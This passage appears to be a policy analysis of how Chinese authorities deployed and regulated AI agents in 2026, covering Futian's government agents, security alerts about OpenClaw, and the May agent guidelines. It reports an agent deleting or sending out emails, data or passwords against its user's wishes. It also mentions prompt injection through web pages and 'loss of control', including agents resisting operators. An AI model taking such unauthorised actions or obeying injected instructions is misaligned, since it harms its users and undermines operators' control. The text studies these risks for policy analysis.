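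Most of the praise comes from Xiao Yanghua, a professor at Fudan University who is also the developer's chief scientist. He told China Daily that the agents could achieve "exponential growth in capability" through self-learning, but its article includes no measurement of this. Li Xiaoming, the Futian data official, spoke mainly about reducing the workload of front-line staff. According to Wei, the district is trying the agents at community service points and will expand their use as it confirms their reliability and compliance. This is more cautious than launching them across the whole district, though Futian was very quick to adopt this kind of software.

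### The warnings about OpenClaw

Four days after Futian's launch, the national computer emergency response centre issued an alert about OpenClaw.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Hazards named |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Futian releases its agents | |
| 9 March | A district in Wuxi publishes draft measures to support the industry | |
| 10 March | The national computer emergency response centre issues an alert | Weak default settings, excessive privileges, stolen credentials, deleted data, malicious plug-ins |
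| By 11 March | Agencies and state companies receive notices against installing OpenClaw | "Security reasons" |
| 22 March | The emergency centre and an industry association publish safety advice | Installations exposed to the public internet |
| 8 May | Three national bodies issue guidelines on agents | Privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, loss of control over behaviour |

The notices to government offices were the strictest response. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that they warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several organisations had to report existing copies to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reports that the ban also covered personal phones for some employees. These reports rest on unnamed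 sources, and Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify them.

These reports do not link the notices to Futian. The notices went out in the days before 11 March, so some may predate Futian's launch. China Daily praised Futian's agents on 13 March, and a state newspaper would have been unlikely to do that if Beijing had wanted to publicly rebuke the district as a warning to others.

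The emergency centre's alert was public, and its reasons are clearer. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) explains that attackers could exploit flaws in the program to take over a computer. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that careless installation had already caused serious security problems. In these scenarios, a hacker rather than the AI takes control from the operator.

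A Chinese college's notice to its users, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, describes the security risks of OpenClaw, agent software that can run system commands, read local files and install extensions. Older versions accept connections from any network by default, and more than 340,000 copies worldwide were open to the public internet. The notice also warns of prompt injection through web pages.

The college also warns that the agent may misunderstand its user and delete or send out emails, business data or passwords, particularly if it runs on a small or old model. An office that installed one of DeepSeek's smaller models to save money would be at greater risk. This is the closest the March warnings come to describing loss of control, because the agent acts against its operator's wishes and the operator may be unable to recover the data. But limiting the agent's permissions and keeping a backup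 would remove most of the danger, and the college does not suggest that the agent would resist being stopped.

Other authorities responded in the same week. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published its own guidelines and that the central bank warned about AI in finance. The advice of 22 March was meant to help individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers run OpenClaw safely, according to Cui (2026) in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

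Local governments were meanwhile offering money to spread OpenClaw. Longgang, which had been quick to install R1, proposed in *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* to subsidise free OpenClaw installation and to reward outstanding projects with up to one million yuan each. Government services were one of the fields it wanted to promote. The Wuxi district offered up to five million yuan in support. At the same time, Beijing was telling offices to keep OpenClaw off their computers. The two policies are consistent if Beijing objected to insecure installations rather than to agents.

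### The guidelines of May 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued the guidelines of 8 May. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say over anything an agent does autonomously.

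In Futian, this could mean that an agent sorts documents by itself, asks an official before requesting a missing permit from an applicant, and never grants the licence. The guidelines do not apply the three categories to particular government decisions. For sensitive sectors, they let regulators decide where agents may work and impose registration, testing and recalls. These conditions are tighter than those of October 2025, when the national guidelines on government models simply encouraged departments to explore agents.

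In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China named "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控) as a risk, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The Chinese phrase is broad and could describe an agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions as well as one that resists its operators.

Geopolitechs writes that many Chinese experts find the more catastrophic scenarios unrealistic because those scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. An operator can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. This argument is reasonable for a well-run system but less reassuring for OpenClaw, whose users were giving it broad access to their computers without setting such limits.

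The May guidelines also promote agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 recommended areas of use, including administrative approvals, courts and public security. The Cyberspace Administration repeated a national target for agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. In July, Chongqing's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set a local target of over 90 percent by 2030. Such targets press officials to adopt agents quickly, despite the guidelines' language on prudence.

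### Police agents by late 2026

The only police system among the 32 cases of December 2025 is Nanjing's "Dr Police" (警博士). It answers residents' questions, suggests the nearest office for matters such as identity cards, and gives them a link to apply online. It resembles Yongchuan's enquiry service more than an independent officer. Nanjing's police forecast that it would take over more than half of the work of staff who answer enquiries.

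The May guidelines encourage agents that recognise abnormal behaviour and warn of threats. In August, Beijing Review described AI as deeply embedded in public security and showed a traffic police robot on duty in Futian, but did not explain which decisions the robot could make. It also called AI a main driver of public safety, citing a 12.8 percent fall in criminal cases in 2025, but a national total cannot show what AI contributed.

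There is no public record of a police force letting an agent dispatch officers, as academics in Nanjing had proposed, or open an investigation. This suggests that such uses were rare or absent, since police forces like to publicise new technology, but the evidence is weak because they would also have reason to hide the most sensitive uses. Rinaldi and Mei warn that the push for AI in internal security, which is meant to remove vulnerabilities, may also create new ones.

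### Whether permissions narrowed

The rules became stricter as the systems became more autonomous, but the systems were also allowed to do more. R1 had mostly produced text for officials to use. Futian's agents could fetch documents and choose their own steps, and Hubei's software could process a pension transfer from start to finish. According to CAICT and Peking University, Longgang had even opened a platform where civil servants could build agents for their own work. Longgang would probably not have let so many people build agents if it had been determined to control them tightly.

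Most of the restraint in March 2026 came from ordinary concerns about data security. The authorities objected to a particular program with weak security settings, while agents with similar abilities kept working in Futian on an approved network. Fear of losing control had some influence by May, when the guidelines reserved certain decisions for people, but it did not lead to a general pause or a ban on agents that change government records.

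China is still drafting a binding safety standard for AI agents, which could provide better evidence. If the standard requires every agent used by government, including those from trusted Chinese suppliers, to have a tested emergency stop and a way to reverse its actions, concern about control will have had a clear effect. Data security will remain the better explanation if the standard deals mainly with passwords, plug-ins and network access.
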